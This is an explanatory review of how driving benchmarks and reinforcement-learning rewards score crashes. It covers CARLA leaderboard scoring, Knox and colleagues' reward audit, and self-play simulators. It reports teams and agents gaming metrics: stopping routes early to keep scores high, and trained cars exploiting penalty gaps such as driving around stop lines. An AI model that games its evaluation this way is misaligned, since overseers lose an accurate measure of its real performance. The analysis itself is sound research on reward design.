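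Chance also affected the scores. Renz and colleagues later submitted the same agent three more times at each of the two longest thresholds. It averaged 5.87 at 2.1 km and 5.8 at 2.4 km, with standard deviations of about 0.8, so the choice between those two distances made no measurable difference. The score gap between 1.3 km and 2.1 km is larger, at nearly 3 points, but each threshold had only one official score in that comparison. For scale, changing how the agent represents its planned path, which eliminated collisions with fixed objects, raised the score by 1.3 points.

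Since every good entry completed less than about 18% of its routes, Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. That inference is weaker evidence than the two teams' own statements, because a car may also fail to get far when it is stuck. One baseline completed 15.2% of its routes with a penalty factor of only 0.10, which does not look like a well-timed stop. The leading entries' penalty factors were between 0.42 and 0.50, closer to the 0.37 that the formula gives for a car that stops at the best moment.

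### Counting infractions per kilometre

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing P with I itself, so that the score depends on how often infractions occur and not on how many there are in total:

normalised score = R × I ≈ 100 · x · I

At a constant infraction rate, the normalised score rises linearly with distance, so completing the route is always best. In the Town 13 test, stopping early cut the first agent's normalised score from 4.94 to 2.27.

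The change also greatly reduces the penalty for each collision. On a completed 10 km route, one vehicle collision lowers the score by 40 points under version 2.0. Under the normalised score, it counts as a tenth of a collision per kilometre, which leaves 100 × 0.6^0.1 = 95 points. A car with no infractions and 1 km to go has 90 points, so finishing the route raises its score even if it is certain to hit another vehicle on the way.

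In their own tests, Zimmerlin and colleagues multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2, so the factor for a vehicle collision fell from 0.6 to 0.12. They did this to keep scores in a familiar range, but it also restores some of the deterrent. One collision on a completed 10 km route then lowers the score by about 19 points, and the break-even collision risk for the last kilometre is 52%, still about twice the 25% under version 2.0. Dividing by distance removes the reason to park, but it does not ensure that crashes carry a large penalty.

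### The formula in version 2.1

The organisers chose a different remedy and left the routes and hazards unchanged. In CARLA's announcement of version 2.1, they explained that participants had learned to end the simulation after completing only part of the route. They blamed the exponential penalty, which made driving on riskier than staying still. They wrote that such strategies "go against the spirit of the leaderboard" because teams were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software.

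CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* set the penalty factor to

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c·n)

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is that type's coefficient. The announcement calls the new penalty linear, but only the denominator is linear. The first infraction costs about as much as before: a pedestrian collision still halves the score, and a vehicle collision leaves 59% of it instead of 60%. Later infractions cost a smaller share of what remains. The table gives the score for a completed route.

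| Vehicle collisions | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 36 | 41.7 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 32.3 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

To see why stopping no longer pays, suppose infractions occur at a constant rate and their coefficients add up to k per kilometre. The score after a fraction x of the route is

S(x) = 100x / (1 + kLx)

and its slope is

S′(x) = 100 / (1 + kLx)²

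The slope is always positive, so every extra kilometre raises the score, but the gain per kilometre soon becomes very small for a car that crashes often. The next table applies all three formulas to a car that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre, which corresponds to I = 0.43. The normalised score here uses the original penalty factors.

| Distance driven | Version 2.0 | Normalised | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
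| 1 km | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 2 km | 3.6 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| 5 km | 0.7 | 20.9 | 7.2 |
| 10.3 km (whole route) | 0.02 | 43.0 | 7.8 |

Under version 2.1, driving the second half of the route adds only 0.6 points to a team's score, but previously it lowered the score.

This result depends on infractions occurring at a constant rate. A car that has driven half its route without an infraction has 50 points. If it completes the route with one vehicle collision, it scores 58.8, but with two it scores 41.7, which is less than it would have kept by stopping halfway. An agent that could recognise an unusually dangerous stretch ahead could therefore still gain by stopping before it. Teams had been stopping at a fixed distance on every route, and the new formula removes the reason to do that.

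It also makes greater risks worth taking as a car's record gets worse. With 1 km of a 10 km route left and no infractions so far, the break-even risk of a vehicle collision is 24%. After five collisions, the car has 20 points and would finish with 22.2 if it avoided a sixth or 19.2 if it didn't, so the break-even risk is 74%. After eight collisions, driving on raises its score even if a ninth is certain. Under version 2.0, the break-even risk is 25% regardless of earlier infractions, because each collision removes the same share of the score.

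### Short routes

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used CARLA benchmark, avoids most of the problem by using short routes. It keeps the product formula but has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one staged hazard. Jia, Yang and colleagues objected that multiplying penalties makes scores on long routes erratic. For example, three drives that each complete 90% of a route but run zero, one or two red lights score 90, 63 and 44.1. They also argued that such heavy penalties encourage overly conservative driving.

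On a route this short, the early-stopping threshold for I falls from 0.907 to about 0.001. That still corresponds to about two collisions per route, but the car would now have to hit two vehicles within 150 metres before stopping early would improve its score.

A car that scores well on short routes can still score poorly on a long one. If it keeps 95% of its points on each 150-metre stretch, it keeps about 1.4% of them after 12.39 km. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast for TransFuser v6, a successor to TransFuser++, which scored 95 on Bench2Drive but 2.65 on the long Town 13 routes, where the density of hazards is similar. Part of that gap arose because the agent had not trained on Town 13. A version trained on that town scored 5.01.

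Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes completed without any infraction. The best TransFuser v6 agent had a driving score of 95.2 and a success rate of 86.8%. Since an infraction-free route scores 100, its failed routes must have averaged about 64 points, close to the score for a completed route with one vehicle collision. The driving score still gives a car most of the points for a route with a crash, which explains the gap between the two metrics more simply than Nguyen and colleagues' account, which attributes it to infractions near the end of a route, when most of the progress is secure. Under the product formula, a collision takes 40% off the score of a completed route wherever it happens, so timing matters only if the collision stops the car from finishing.

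The driving score in *VehicleArena* (2026) starts at 100 and falls to zero after any at-fault collision or red-light violation. Lesser faults subtract fixed amounts, such as 20 points for five seconds of speeding or for a near miss with a pedestrian, and the total cannot fall below zero. A car therefore cannot make up for a collision by driving further, but later faults cannot lower its score either.

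### Results since the change

*ETA* (2025) notes that the official test server had temporarily stopped accepting submissions by December 2024, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as inactive. Evidence about the replacement scores therefore comes mainly from researchers' own tests on public routes, where nobody is competing for a place on the official ranking.

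Researchers have not settled on one formula. *Safety2Drive* (2025) adopts the version 2.1 penalty, while *SafeDrive* (2026) still uses the product formula for Bench2Drive. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses the normalised score for the long Town 13 routes because the official score can fall as a car drives further, even if its infraction rate stays the same. Its planner, which receives the true positions of other road users, completed 90.6% of its routes and had a normalised score of 28.6, compared with 61.55 for the rule-based planner PDM-Lite. When trained without data from Town 13, it scored 13.4.

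Nguyen and colleagues use the normalised score on these routes for the same reason. With Town 13 withheld from training, TransFuser v6 completed 39.7% of its routes, less than the 50.2% of the older TransFuser++, but its driving score was higher, at 2.65 compared with 1.08. The normalised score also rose, from 2.12 to 4.04, and the infraction factor per kilometre improved from 0.04 to 0.22, so the newer agent did drive more safely and didn't score higher just because it got less far and had fewer chances to crash.

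Koran and colleagues tested TransFuser++ on the same routes under the version 2.1 formula, without early stopping. They call the old formula flawed, and they wanted a fair baseline for a module that warns the driving network of likely collisions. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Agent | Collisions per km | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TransFuser++ | 1.647 | 39.3% | 0.182 | 4.44 |
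| With a first version of the warning module | 1.871 | 36.2% | 0.187 | 4.44 |
| With the final version | 1.609 | 41.9% | 0.217 | 5.07 |

The first version of the module made the agent crash 14% more often per kilometre and complete less of its routes, but the driving score did not change. The final version raised the score by 14%, although collisions per kilometre fell by only 2%. The original agent had about eight collisions per route. At that level, a ninth vehicle collision lowers the score by about 10% under scoring version 2.1, compared with 40% under version 2.0.

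## What crash rates do published driving rewards accept?

Knox and colleagues applied the same kind of arithmetic to published reward functions in a 2021 preprint, which appeared in a journal in 2023. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, studied ten closely, and could calculate how a crash affects the return for nine of those. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked a drive that ends in a crash above leaving the car parked. The other two ranked parking above a drive that was certain to end in a crash, but still favoured driving at crash rates far above those of drunk teenage drivers. Several reward functions from 2025 and 2026 are similarly tolerant of crashes, although the cars trained on them can crash much less often than the rewards would permit.

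### A certain crash or a parked car

The 19 papers include every one Knox and colleagues found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from specialist autonomous-driving venues. The ten they studied closely date from 2017 to 2020. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the events that end an episode, so the researchers wrote to request the missing details for the other nine. In one of the ten tasks the car could not collide with anything, which left nine reward functions to test.

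For each reward function, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never moves. They presumed that anyone with a stake would prefer the car that never moves. They summed the rewards without discounting and assumed a 1 km route where they had too little information to estimate its length. The table gives both returns and the return for a completed drive. Each reward function has its own scale, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

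| Task and year | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing a junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| CARLA roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA's launch paper, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA, starting from imitation, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| CARLA, with a motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
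| CARLA, general urban driving, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The parked car has a higher return than the crash in only the first two rows. In six of the other seven, a car that crashes halfway along the route receives between 47% and 50% of the return for a completed drive, so the collision itself barely reduces the return.

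The reward function in CARLA's launch paper gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that does the maximum damage, so the car regains the lost points in a fiftieth of a millimetre. If the car leaves its lane completely during the crash, it loses another 2 points, which it regains in 2 metres. The 2018 reward function for training that starts from imitation subtracts 100 points for a collision, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h at every step. At 60 km/h and ten steps a second, the car regains 100 points in less than a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues also assumed that the crash would push the car into the oncoming lane for a second, which subtracts another 1,000 points. The car regains the full 1,100 in under two seconds.

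The reward function with a motion planner has a different flaw. It penalizes the car for driving below its desired speed, so a parked car loses about 10 points a second for six minutes, then another 50 for running out of time, which is the same penalty as for a collision.

Discounting would not reverse any of these seven results. The car collects its rewards before it crashes, so discounting shrinks the crash penalty more than it shrinks the rewards.

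### From returns to kilometres per collision

The two reward functions that passed this test need a finer one, based on their indifference points. The crash probability q at which driving and parking are equally good satisfies

(1 − q) × G(completed) + q × G(crash) = G(parked)

which gives

q = [G(completed) − G(parked)] / [G(completed) − G(crash)]

This is the break-even calculation again, with parking as the safe option. The seven rewards that failed the first test have no indifference point, because they give driving a higher return than parking even when a crash is certain.

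Knox and colleagues convert the result to a distance so that they can compare it with human drivers. For every crash, a car completes (1 − q)/q drives on average, and it also covers half a route on the drive that ends in the crash. On a route of L kilometres, that gives

kilometres per collision = [(1 − q)/q + 0.5] × L

The junction task from 2018 shows how this works. The car loses 0.01 points at every 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the far side. Knox and colleagues assume a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps. A completed crossing therefore returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A parked car loses 0.01 at each of 100 steps before the 20-second time limit, so it returns −1. The indifference point is

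q = (0.8 + 1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.165

so the reward function favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5% of its crossings, or about one in six. This is one collision in every 0.11 km.

The 2019 reward function for driving among pedestrians is the strictest of the nine. It subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second, so even a crash at walking pace loses more than 1,000 points. Its indifference point is a crash probability of 3.8%. (The audit's appendix lists a return of −515.71 for the crash, but its own formula gives about −2,342, which produces the published indifference point.) Each drive covers only 40 metres, so a 3.8% risk per drive amounts to one collision per 1.02 km.

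Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions among US drivers. They set a low standard by taking the crash rate of 16- and 17-year-olds, the age group with the most collisions per kilometre, and multiplying it by 37, the estimated increase in risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would accept a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

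By that ratio, the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision. At the same rate, a car in the junction task would make 100,000 crossings per collision, and each completed crossing earns 1.8 points more than staying parked. To demand that rate, a designer would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10.

### How much the audit can show

Nine reward functions are a small sample, and Knox and colleagues arbitrarily chose which ten papers to study closely. They examined the other nine papers less thoroughly but expected a similar share to fail the first test. The literature has grown a great deal since then. Delavari and colleagues reviewed around 100 papers that use CARLA, just one of the simulators in use. The audit is good evidence that the problem was common in prominent work before 2021, but it doesn't show how common the problem is now. Few researchers seem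 to have repeated the audit. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues looked for a general method of validating driving rewards and found only this audit's manual checks.

The indifference points also depend on assumptions about the task. Nearly all the papers discounted future rewards during training, but the audit did not. Applying the junction paper's discount factor of 0.99 at every step lowers its indifference point from 16.5% to about 13%. The time limit has a larger effect. In the same paper, the limit is 60 seconds instead of 20 when something blocks the car's view of the junction, so a parked car loses 3 points instead of 1. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the indifference point rises to 35%, although the reward function is unchanged. Across these variations, the distance per collision ranges from about 50 to 145 metres, still far below 2,000 km.

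The human figures are even rougher because police reports miss many minor collisions, while a simulator can record every one. But even if the reports included only one collision in ten, the strictest reward function would accept about 200 times the drunk teenager's crash rate.

Comparing collisions per kilometre also makes the reward function look worse than it should, because its task consists entirely of crossing a junction, while human drivers cover many of their kilometres on easier roads. Comparing collisions per junction is fairer. If a human driver met only one junction per kilometre, the drunk teenager would cross about 2,000 junctions per collision, compared with about six for a car at the indifference point.

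One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it. The other eight also used simulators, and no real-world deployment was imminent. Designers can also make a reward lenient on purpose to help early learning, although the leniency need only be temporary.

### Four reward functions from 2025 and 2026

For a reward function with only a goal reward and a crash penalty, the test becomes very simple. If a parked car gets zero, the indifference point is

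q = goal reward / (goal reward + crash penalty)

The table applies this to three recent reward functions, leaving out their smaller terms. The last column converts the result to a distance on a hypothetical 100-metre route.

| Reward function | Goal | Crash penalty | Indifference point | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneFactory | 45 | 6 | 88% | 63 m |
| Ethics-aware, hitting a vehicle | 25 | 10 | 71% | 90 m |
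| Ethics-aware, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | 15 | 62.5% | 110 m |
| BehaviorBench, simple, at 10 m/s | 1 | 1.5 | 40% | 200 m |
| BehaviorBench, complex, at 10 m/s | 1 | 4 | 20% | 450 m |

The crash penalty must be about 20,000 times the goal reward to require 2,000 km per collision on such a route, but the largest ratio in the table is 4.

The first row comes from *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a simulator that runs many scenes at once with realistic tyres and suspension. Its cars gain 45 points for reaching the goal and lose 6 for a collision, so the indifference point is 45/51, or 88%. The smaller terms also matter. A car earns 2 points per metre of progress, so a crash halfway along a 100-metre route returns 100 − 6 = 94 points.

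The return for a parked car depends on where it stands. It loses 0.05 points per step for being idle but can earn up to 0.08 per step for good lane position. Over a full episode of 1,500 steps, a car parked well outside its lane loses at least 75 points, while one parked perfectly in the lane centre gains up to 45. A car that crashes halfway scores higher than both on any route longer than about 51 metres.

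SceneFactory also deducts 20 points for touching the edge of the road but only 6 for hitting another vehicle. Both events end the drive, so a car that cannot avoid one or the other scores higher by hitting the vehicle, unless the small penalties for near misses outweigh the 14-point difference.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. The larger penalty lowers the indifference point only from 71% to 62.5%. Leaving the road also loses 15 points. Training uses a separate safety cost as well, so the reward function is not the agent's only incentive to drive safely.

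*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents BehaviorBench, a set of driving tests that is the strictest of the three. Its simple reward function gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.5 + 0.1v for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second. The indifference point falls as the impact speed rises, from 50% at 5 metres per second to 40% at 10 and 29% at 20. A more complex version subtracts 3 + 0.1v, which lowers the indifference point at 10 metres per second from 40% to 20%. The table excludes this version's small terms for comfort and lane position.

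BehaviorBench's score for finished agents is more lenient than either reward function. It is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. A parked car therefore scores the same as one that crashes, so no crash rate makes parking the better choice.

A reward for distance makes the test depend on the length of the route. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, trained a car in MetaDrive with 1 point per metre and a crash penalty of 40, eight times the simulator's default. If a car earns k points per metre and loses C for a crash, a crash halfway along a route of L metres returns kL/2 − C. This is above zero whenever

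L > 2C/k

With a penalty of 40, a car that is sure to crash halfway scores more than a parked car on any route longer than 80 metres. With MetaDrive's default penalty of 5, this happens on any route longer than 10 metres. These figures leave out Li and colleagues' small terms for speed and lane position. The bonus for completing the route doesn't affect them because neither car receives it. Any fixed penalty can make parking score higher on short routes and crashing score higher on longer ones, even though the crash is equally bad.

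These four examples show that the pattern Knox and colleagues found in papers from 2017 to 2020 has not disappeared, but they are too few to establish how common such rewards are today.

A reward function with penalties and no reward for progress passes the test because it always ranks parking above a crash, but it can produce a car that barely drives. *DriveMind* (2025) included agents with such rewards in its comparisons, and they learned to stand almost still. A useful reward function must rank good driving above parking and bad driving below it, and the indifference point marks the boundary between the two.

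### What a reward permits and how a trained car drives

An indifference point of 88% is the crash rate at which driving and parking earn the same average reward. It is not a prediction of how often a trained car will crash, because an agent can also earn more by driving more carefully. Counting only SceneFactory's goal reward and collision penalty, a parked car scores 0, a car that crashes on half its drives averages 19.5 points, and one that crashes on 5% of them averages 42.45.

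How much risk the agent takes depends on what it gains by taking it. Suppose a SceneFactory car is five seconds from its goal and could save one second by forcing its way through a gap. Without discounting, and with only the goal and collision terms, arriving sooner earns nothing extra, so the agent has no reason to accept any risk. SceneFactory trains with a discount factor of 0.99 at 30 steps a second, which makes the goal worth 10.0 points from five seconds away and 13.5 from four. If any crash would happen at once, forcing through is then worthwhile at crash risks of up to

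(13.5 − 10.0) / (13.5 + 6) = 0.18

The reward function is the same in both cases, and its undiscounted indifference point is still 88%. The 18% figure is a better guide to how a well-trained agent would behave in that gap.

Zhu and colleagues' agent crashed much less often than you might expect from either figure. In 64 scenes it had not seen in training, 4.6% of the 624 cars collided with another vehicle and 80.1% reached their goals. Cars kept driving after a collision, so a car could collide and still reach its goal. In a second test, with destinations 10 to 100 metres away, 5.0% of cars collided. That is at least one collision for every 2 km of planned route, which is still far from safe driving. However, the simulator counts any contact above 25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 2.5 kg object, so many of these collisions might be too minor to appear in a police report.

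*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) describes a more extreme example, an agent trained on 1.6 billion km of driving in the Gigaflow simulator. Copies of the agent learn there by sharing the road. The agent averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents, which would be about 1.5 million km even at an average speed of 10 km/h.

Both Sisask and colleagues and Distelzweig and colleagues modelled their reward functions on Gigaflow's. In Sisask and colleagues' version, a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts at most 2 points, and each waypoint on the route adds 0.25. Ignoring the smaller terms, a drive with more than 16 waypoints therefore returns more than parking even if the car crashes halfway. If Gigaflow's own penalties are of similar size, its agent crashes far less often than its reward function would permit. CaRL's agent was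 likewise much safer than its reward function required.

An agent trained with a strict reward function may still crash because it has not learned to drive well. To distinguish poor training from a lenient reward function, researchers would have to report the return their agents achieved alongside the crash rate. Knox and colleagues found that most of the papers they examined in detail used measures other than return to evaluate agents, so when those agents crashed often, readers could not tell how much each cause contributed.

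Trial-and-error tuning can also hide how lenient a reward function is. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Zhu and colleagues also report tuning SceneFactory's weights extensively. This process tests a reward function only against the behaviour that one algorithm learns in limited training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train for longer after settling on a reward function, which gives the agent more time to find risks that the reward function makes worthwhile.

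## Do simulated drivers take more risks when penalties are small?

Simulated drivers take more risks when penalties are small, especially when the penalty is close to zero. Above a modest size, increasing the penalty often changes little. The most direct evidence comes from the Tartu simulator, which assigns each car its own random penalties. In another simulator, fewer than 1% of cars crashed in a scene even though the penalty for a crash was smaller than the reward for one goal, mainly because crashing rarely gained them anything. Few experiments vary one penalty while keeping everything else the same.

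### One network, many penalties

Sisask and colleagues scaled each car's collision and off-road penalties by random coefficients between 0 and 1, and gave those coefficients to the policy network as inputs. The same network drove every car, so it could learn to drive carefully when a coefficient was high and carelessly when it was low. To check whether it did, they counted crashes by coefficient over the last 10% of a training run covering 57 years of simulated driving.

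Cars hit the edge of the road more often when the off-road coefficient was low, but raising it above about 0.25 did not reduce the frequency further. Sisask and colleagues suggest that cars gain little from hitting the edge unless the coefficient is very low, and the reward values support this. At the speed limit, a car reaches a waypoint worth 0.25 points about every five seconds, so it earns roughly 0.05 points a second. Hitting the edge at 10 metres per second loses twice the coefficient, which is 0.2 points (four seconds of driving) at a coefficient of 0.1 and 0.5 points (ten seconds) at 0.25. Few shortcuts over a kerb save ten seconds, so a higher coefficient would deter few additional ones.

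The levelling-off could also mean that the network had not learned to distinguish a coefficient of 0.3 from one of 0.9. But it did respond closely to another input, which set how far to the left or right of the lane centre each car should drive. This makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't prove it. If the first explanation is right, capping the off-road penalty at a quarter of its maximum would have changed very little, while capping it at a twentieth would have caused more cars to leave the road.

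Both cars had a coefficient below 0.1 in 8% of collisions, but in only 1% of pairs on the road. At least one car did in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% of pairs on the road, given that the simulator draws the coefficients independently.

| Cars with a coefficient below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Frequency relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 0.6 |
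| One | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| Both | 1% | 8% | 8 |

One careless driver makes a collision about 3.6 times as likely, and a second multiplies that risk by about 3.5. A careful driver cannot fully compensate for a careless one, as Sisask and colleagues also observe. Giving some cars a small penalty therefore also raises the crash rate of cars with large penalties.

These figures do not isolate the effect of penalty size, because a collision also ends the drive for any car with a coefficient of 0.5 or more. More than half of the cars above 0.1 meet that threshold, so they miss later waypoints in addition to receiving the penalty. Cars below 0.5 keep driving and can crash again, which may inflate their share of collisions. Leaving the road also ends the drive at 0.5 or more, but its frequency shows no further drop at 0.5, so termination seems to have made little difference there. The effects of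 penalty size and termination are harder to separate for collisions. The figures are also shares of a total, not crashes per kilometre at each coefficient.

### Rules without a penalty, and a penalty with a gap

The Tartu reward function has no penalty for ignoring a stop line, because the map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. In CARLA, where failing to stop at a stop sign is a violation, the trained car often broke this rule. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 violations and found that the car had nobody to yield to in 62% of them. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

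The car learned from the collision penalty to avoid crashes, but it did not learn who has priority. It was tested in 63 scenes in which a car on a side road and a car on the main road would collide if neither slowed down. No collisions occurred, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. When a pedestrian was already on a crosswalk, the car drove across in front of them in 15% of cases.

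Running a red light does carry a penalty, and its size was not the problem here. About 84% of the 110 violations the researchers inspected occurred because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently. CARLA penalizes a car that has crossed the stop line but has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, and the training simulator does not. In the other 16%, the car went around the end of the stop line by driving through the oncoming lane.

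These tests set every coefficient to its maximum, so crossing a red line would have lost a full point, the reward for about 20 seconds of driving. No light in training stays red for more than ten seconds at a time, so waiting lost less reward than crossing the line. Driving around the line lost even less, since a car that never touches it incurs no penalty, whatever its size. A larger penalty could only have made the detour more attractive compared with crossing. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red, which would apply to both routes.

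Such a gap does not always lead to the same behaviour. As far as the researchers can tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, but its agent ran very few red lights in CARLA.

### Three-quarters of a point for a crash

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, GPUDrive cars earn 1 point for reaching their goal and lose 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The goal is the place where a recorded human driver ended up, and each car has nine seconds to reach it. Cars keep driving after a crash, so a car that has one penalized collision and then reaches its goal finishes with 0.25 points, more than a parked car gets. If a car can reach its goal only by a risky manoeuvre, taking the risk earns more reward than missing the goal, even if one collision is certain, provided the car can still arrive.

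This calculation depends on how the simulator penalizes prolonged contact, which the paper leaves unclear. Its formula subtracts 0.75 at every step in which the car is in collision, while the text describes one penalty per collision event, so the results differ whenever contact lasts more than one step. Suppose a car touches another for half a second, which is five steps, and then reaches the goal. Under the formula, it loses 3.75 points and finishes with −2.75, far worse than parking. With a single penalty, it finishes with 0.25.

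The trained cars rarely crashed. In 10,000 scenes they had not seen before, 99.81% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road, averaged over scenes. Many of these cars started next to their goals and hardly had to move. Without them, the reported rates were 99.40% for reaching goals, 0.5% for collisions and 0.6% for leaving the road.

A weak penalty is often enough here because the car rarely gains anything by crashing. The recorded drivers all reached the same endpoints within nine seconds, so a safe route to the full goal reward nearly always exists, and taking a risk can only save time. Suppose the car can reach the goal in three seconds through a tight gap, or in four if it waits. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, arriving is worth 0.740 points through the gap and 0.669 after waiting. If a crash loses 0.75 points at once but does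 not delay the car, the two choices are equal when the risk of crashing is 0.071/0.75, or about 9%. That is a very high risk, but it affects the crash rate only where such gaps appear and the car cannot pass through them safely.

The paper reports that when the goal is far away, cars try to squeeze past others and through narrow lanes to arrive within the nine-second limit, and they collide and leave the road more often. A car that waits in those scenes loses the full point for reaching the goal. Long routes may also be harder in other ways, so the time limit may not explain all of the difference.

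The percentages are also low partly because the drives are short. A collision rate of 0.5% per nine-second scene is one collision every 30 minutes. At an average of 30 km/h, that would be one every 15 km. The paper's figure for human drivers in San Francisco is one crash every 24,800 km.

The appendix describes an alternative with no crash penalty, in which the simulator removes a car as soon as it crashes. The car can then no longer reach its goal, which is worth 0.90 points from one second away and 0.61 from five. Close to the goal, a car therefore loses more by being removed than by taking a penalty of 0.75 and driving on. Removal also avoids a problem that explicit penalties can cause early in training, when cars move at random and hit things much more often than they reach their goals. According to the paper, penalized cars may then learn to stand still unless they explore enough.

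*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a later study with the same kind of goal, sets both penalties at 1 point. One penalized collision cancels the goal reward, so a car that reaches its goal after crashing once scores the same as a parked car.

### Gigaflow and its successors

Gigaflow's cars also draw their own reward weights and receive them as inputs. According to Sisask and colleagues, its agent drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in a long test against copies of itself. Three simulators from 2026 build on this design. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues) uses it to train a teacher for camera-based drivers. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues) trains cars directly on simple rendered images. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues) fills real street maps with randomly generated traffic,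 roadworks and jaywalkers.

All three use the same collision penalty, C + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second and C varies from 0 to 3 between cars. Yin and colleagues say their addition to Gigaflow's reward function was a speeding penalty, which suggests that Gigaflow's collision penalty also had this form. The table compares this penalty with the Tartu version.

| Simulator | Collision penalty | Range at 10 m/s | Reward per goal or waypoint | After a collision |
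|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tartu | C(1 + 0.1v), C from 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.25 | Drive ends if C ≥ 0.5 |
| Rowe and colleagues | C + 0.1v, C from 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 1 | Car halts in place |
| Yin and colleagues | C + 0.1v, C from 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 1 | Car halts in place |
| Wu and colleagues | C + 0.1v, C from 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 1 | Depends on the settings |

In Tartu, the coefficient multiplies the whole penalty, so a car with C = 0 loses no points for hitting others. In the three newer simulators, the coefficient does not remove the speed term, so even the most careless car loses 1 point for a collision at 10 metres per second.

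The range of break-even risks for C from 0 to 3 is much narrower still when a crash halts the car, because the car also loses the points it would have earned in the rest of the drive. Yin and colleagues report that one of their agents, which receives exact positions instead of images, reached an average of 15.4 goals in a 128-second drive at medium traffic density. At that pace and with their discount factor of 0.999, the second half of a drive is worth about 5 points. A crash halfway through therefore loses the most careless car about 6 points and the most careful one about 9. For a manoeuvre that gains 0.1 points, the break-even risk is 1.6% for the most careless car and 1.1% for the most careful.

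Agents trained with similar penalties have differed greatly in safety. The camera-based agent in *Pictura* drove about 34 km per infraction at medium density, while Gigaflow's agent drove roughly 90,000 times as far. The tests are not equivalent, since Yin and colleagues count red-light violations and use different traffic, but the penalty can hardly explain a gap this large. Gigaflow's agent also trained on 1.6 billion km of driving, compared with about 35 million km for the *Pictura* agent.

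*Pictura* offers a cleaner comparison, because its two agents trained with the same reward function for the same number of steps. The camera-based agent ran a red light in 5.8% of drives, compared with 0.9% for the agent that receives exact positions and light states. Yin and colleagues suspect that the lights are too small in the low-resolution images. The camera-based agent may have learned to stop at red lights but fail to detect them.

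Wu and colleagues tested their agent on nuPlan's standard scenes with traffic that reacts to the car. It scored 99.0 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, ahead of Gigaflow (98.4), CaRL (97.1) and a leading rule-based planner (97.9). Their penalties are small, and oddly, running a stop sign loses 5 points while a collision at 10 metres per second loses at most 4. The agent still avoids collisions well, which again suggests that most driving situations do not force a choice between running a stop sign and colliding.

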